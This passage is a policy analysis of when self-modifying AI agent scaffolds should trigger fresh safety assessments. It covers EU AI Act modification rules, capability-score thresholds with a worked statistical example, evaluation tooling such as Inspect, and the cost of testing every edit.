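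The EU Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, apply to the whole system, not only the model. A scaffold change that nobody foresaw in the original assessment can count as a "substantial modification". But the Act exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the provider described those changes in advance. A developer might try to use this exemption for a self-modifying scaffold, but would struggle to describe in advance every tool an agent might write.

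### Better reasons to test again

Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The article is part of a project at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Thresholds based on configurations suit this problem because an agent's configuration can change while its weights stay the same. Such a rule could require more tests for an agent that can edit its own improver than for one that can only add facts to its memory.

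A more direct approach is to measure the agent's capabilities regularly and begin a full assessment when they have risen enough. Suppose a company gives an agent 200 private tasks and it solves about half. If the company repeats the test later, chance alone will often change the score by around 5 points, since the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05.

A rise of 10 points would be a reasonable trigger. The company should compare each score with the one from the last full assessment. Otherwise, twenty edits that each add one point could raise the score by 20 points without triggering a review.

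A general test can still miss a narrow danger. For example, Davidson and colleagues note that connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals might hardly affect its score on programming tasks. A company would therefore also need to reassess an agent whenever the agent gains access to something dangerous, whatever its score.

The company must also know which scaffold it tested last time. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, already makes this possible by storing an agent's tools and set-up as files with version histories. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that Inspect doesn't record whether an agent has extended what it can do during a task, for instance by writing a new tool.

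### The case against testing every change

Full assessments can involve outside experts, laboratory studies and weeks of attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. No company could repeat all this for each of the 1,000 daily edits in the earlier example, and many of those edits would not change what the agents can do.

More frequent testing can make the tests worse. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after three months of improvements, but extended this to six months because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. This is one company's explanation for relaxing its own rule, but the problem is plausible. A quick, regular test that occasionally triggers a full assessment would avoid most of this problem.

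The number of outside developers is a harder problem. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training for some improvements cost less than 0.01% of the original training. For GPT-4, whose training computation cost $50 million by an estimate they cite, that would be less than $5,000. A scaffold edit needs no training. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the study, concluded in a summary with the same title that regulators can no longer focus only on organisations with a lot of computing power.

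But a rule for everyone who edits a scaffold would cover thousands of small companies and hobbyists, nearly all of whom run harmless agents. SB 53 avoids this by placing no direct duty on organisations that only buy or use tools based on frontier models, as Secure Privacy explains. The model's developer can't test all these scaffolds, because it sees the requests that reach its model but usually not the code that produced them.

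The objections are much weaker for agents that do AI research inside the largest developers. There are few such companies, they can see every edit, and their agents may affect the next generation of models. Google DeepMind already classes the automation of AI research as a high-risk internal use. For scaffolds outside these companies, developers have to rely mainly on a sufficient margin at release and on monitoring afterwards. If they publish a model's weights, they lose most of that monitoring, so the margin has to allow for scaffolds that nobody has built yet.
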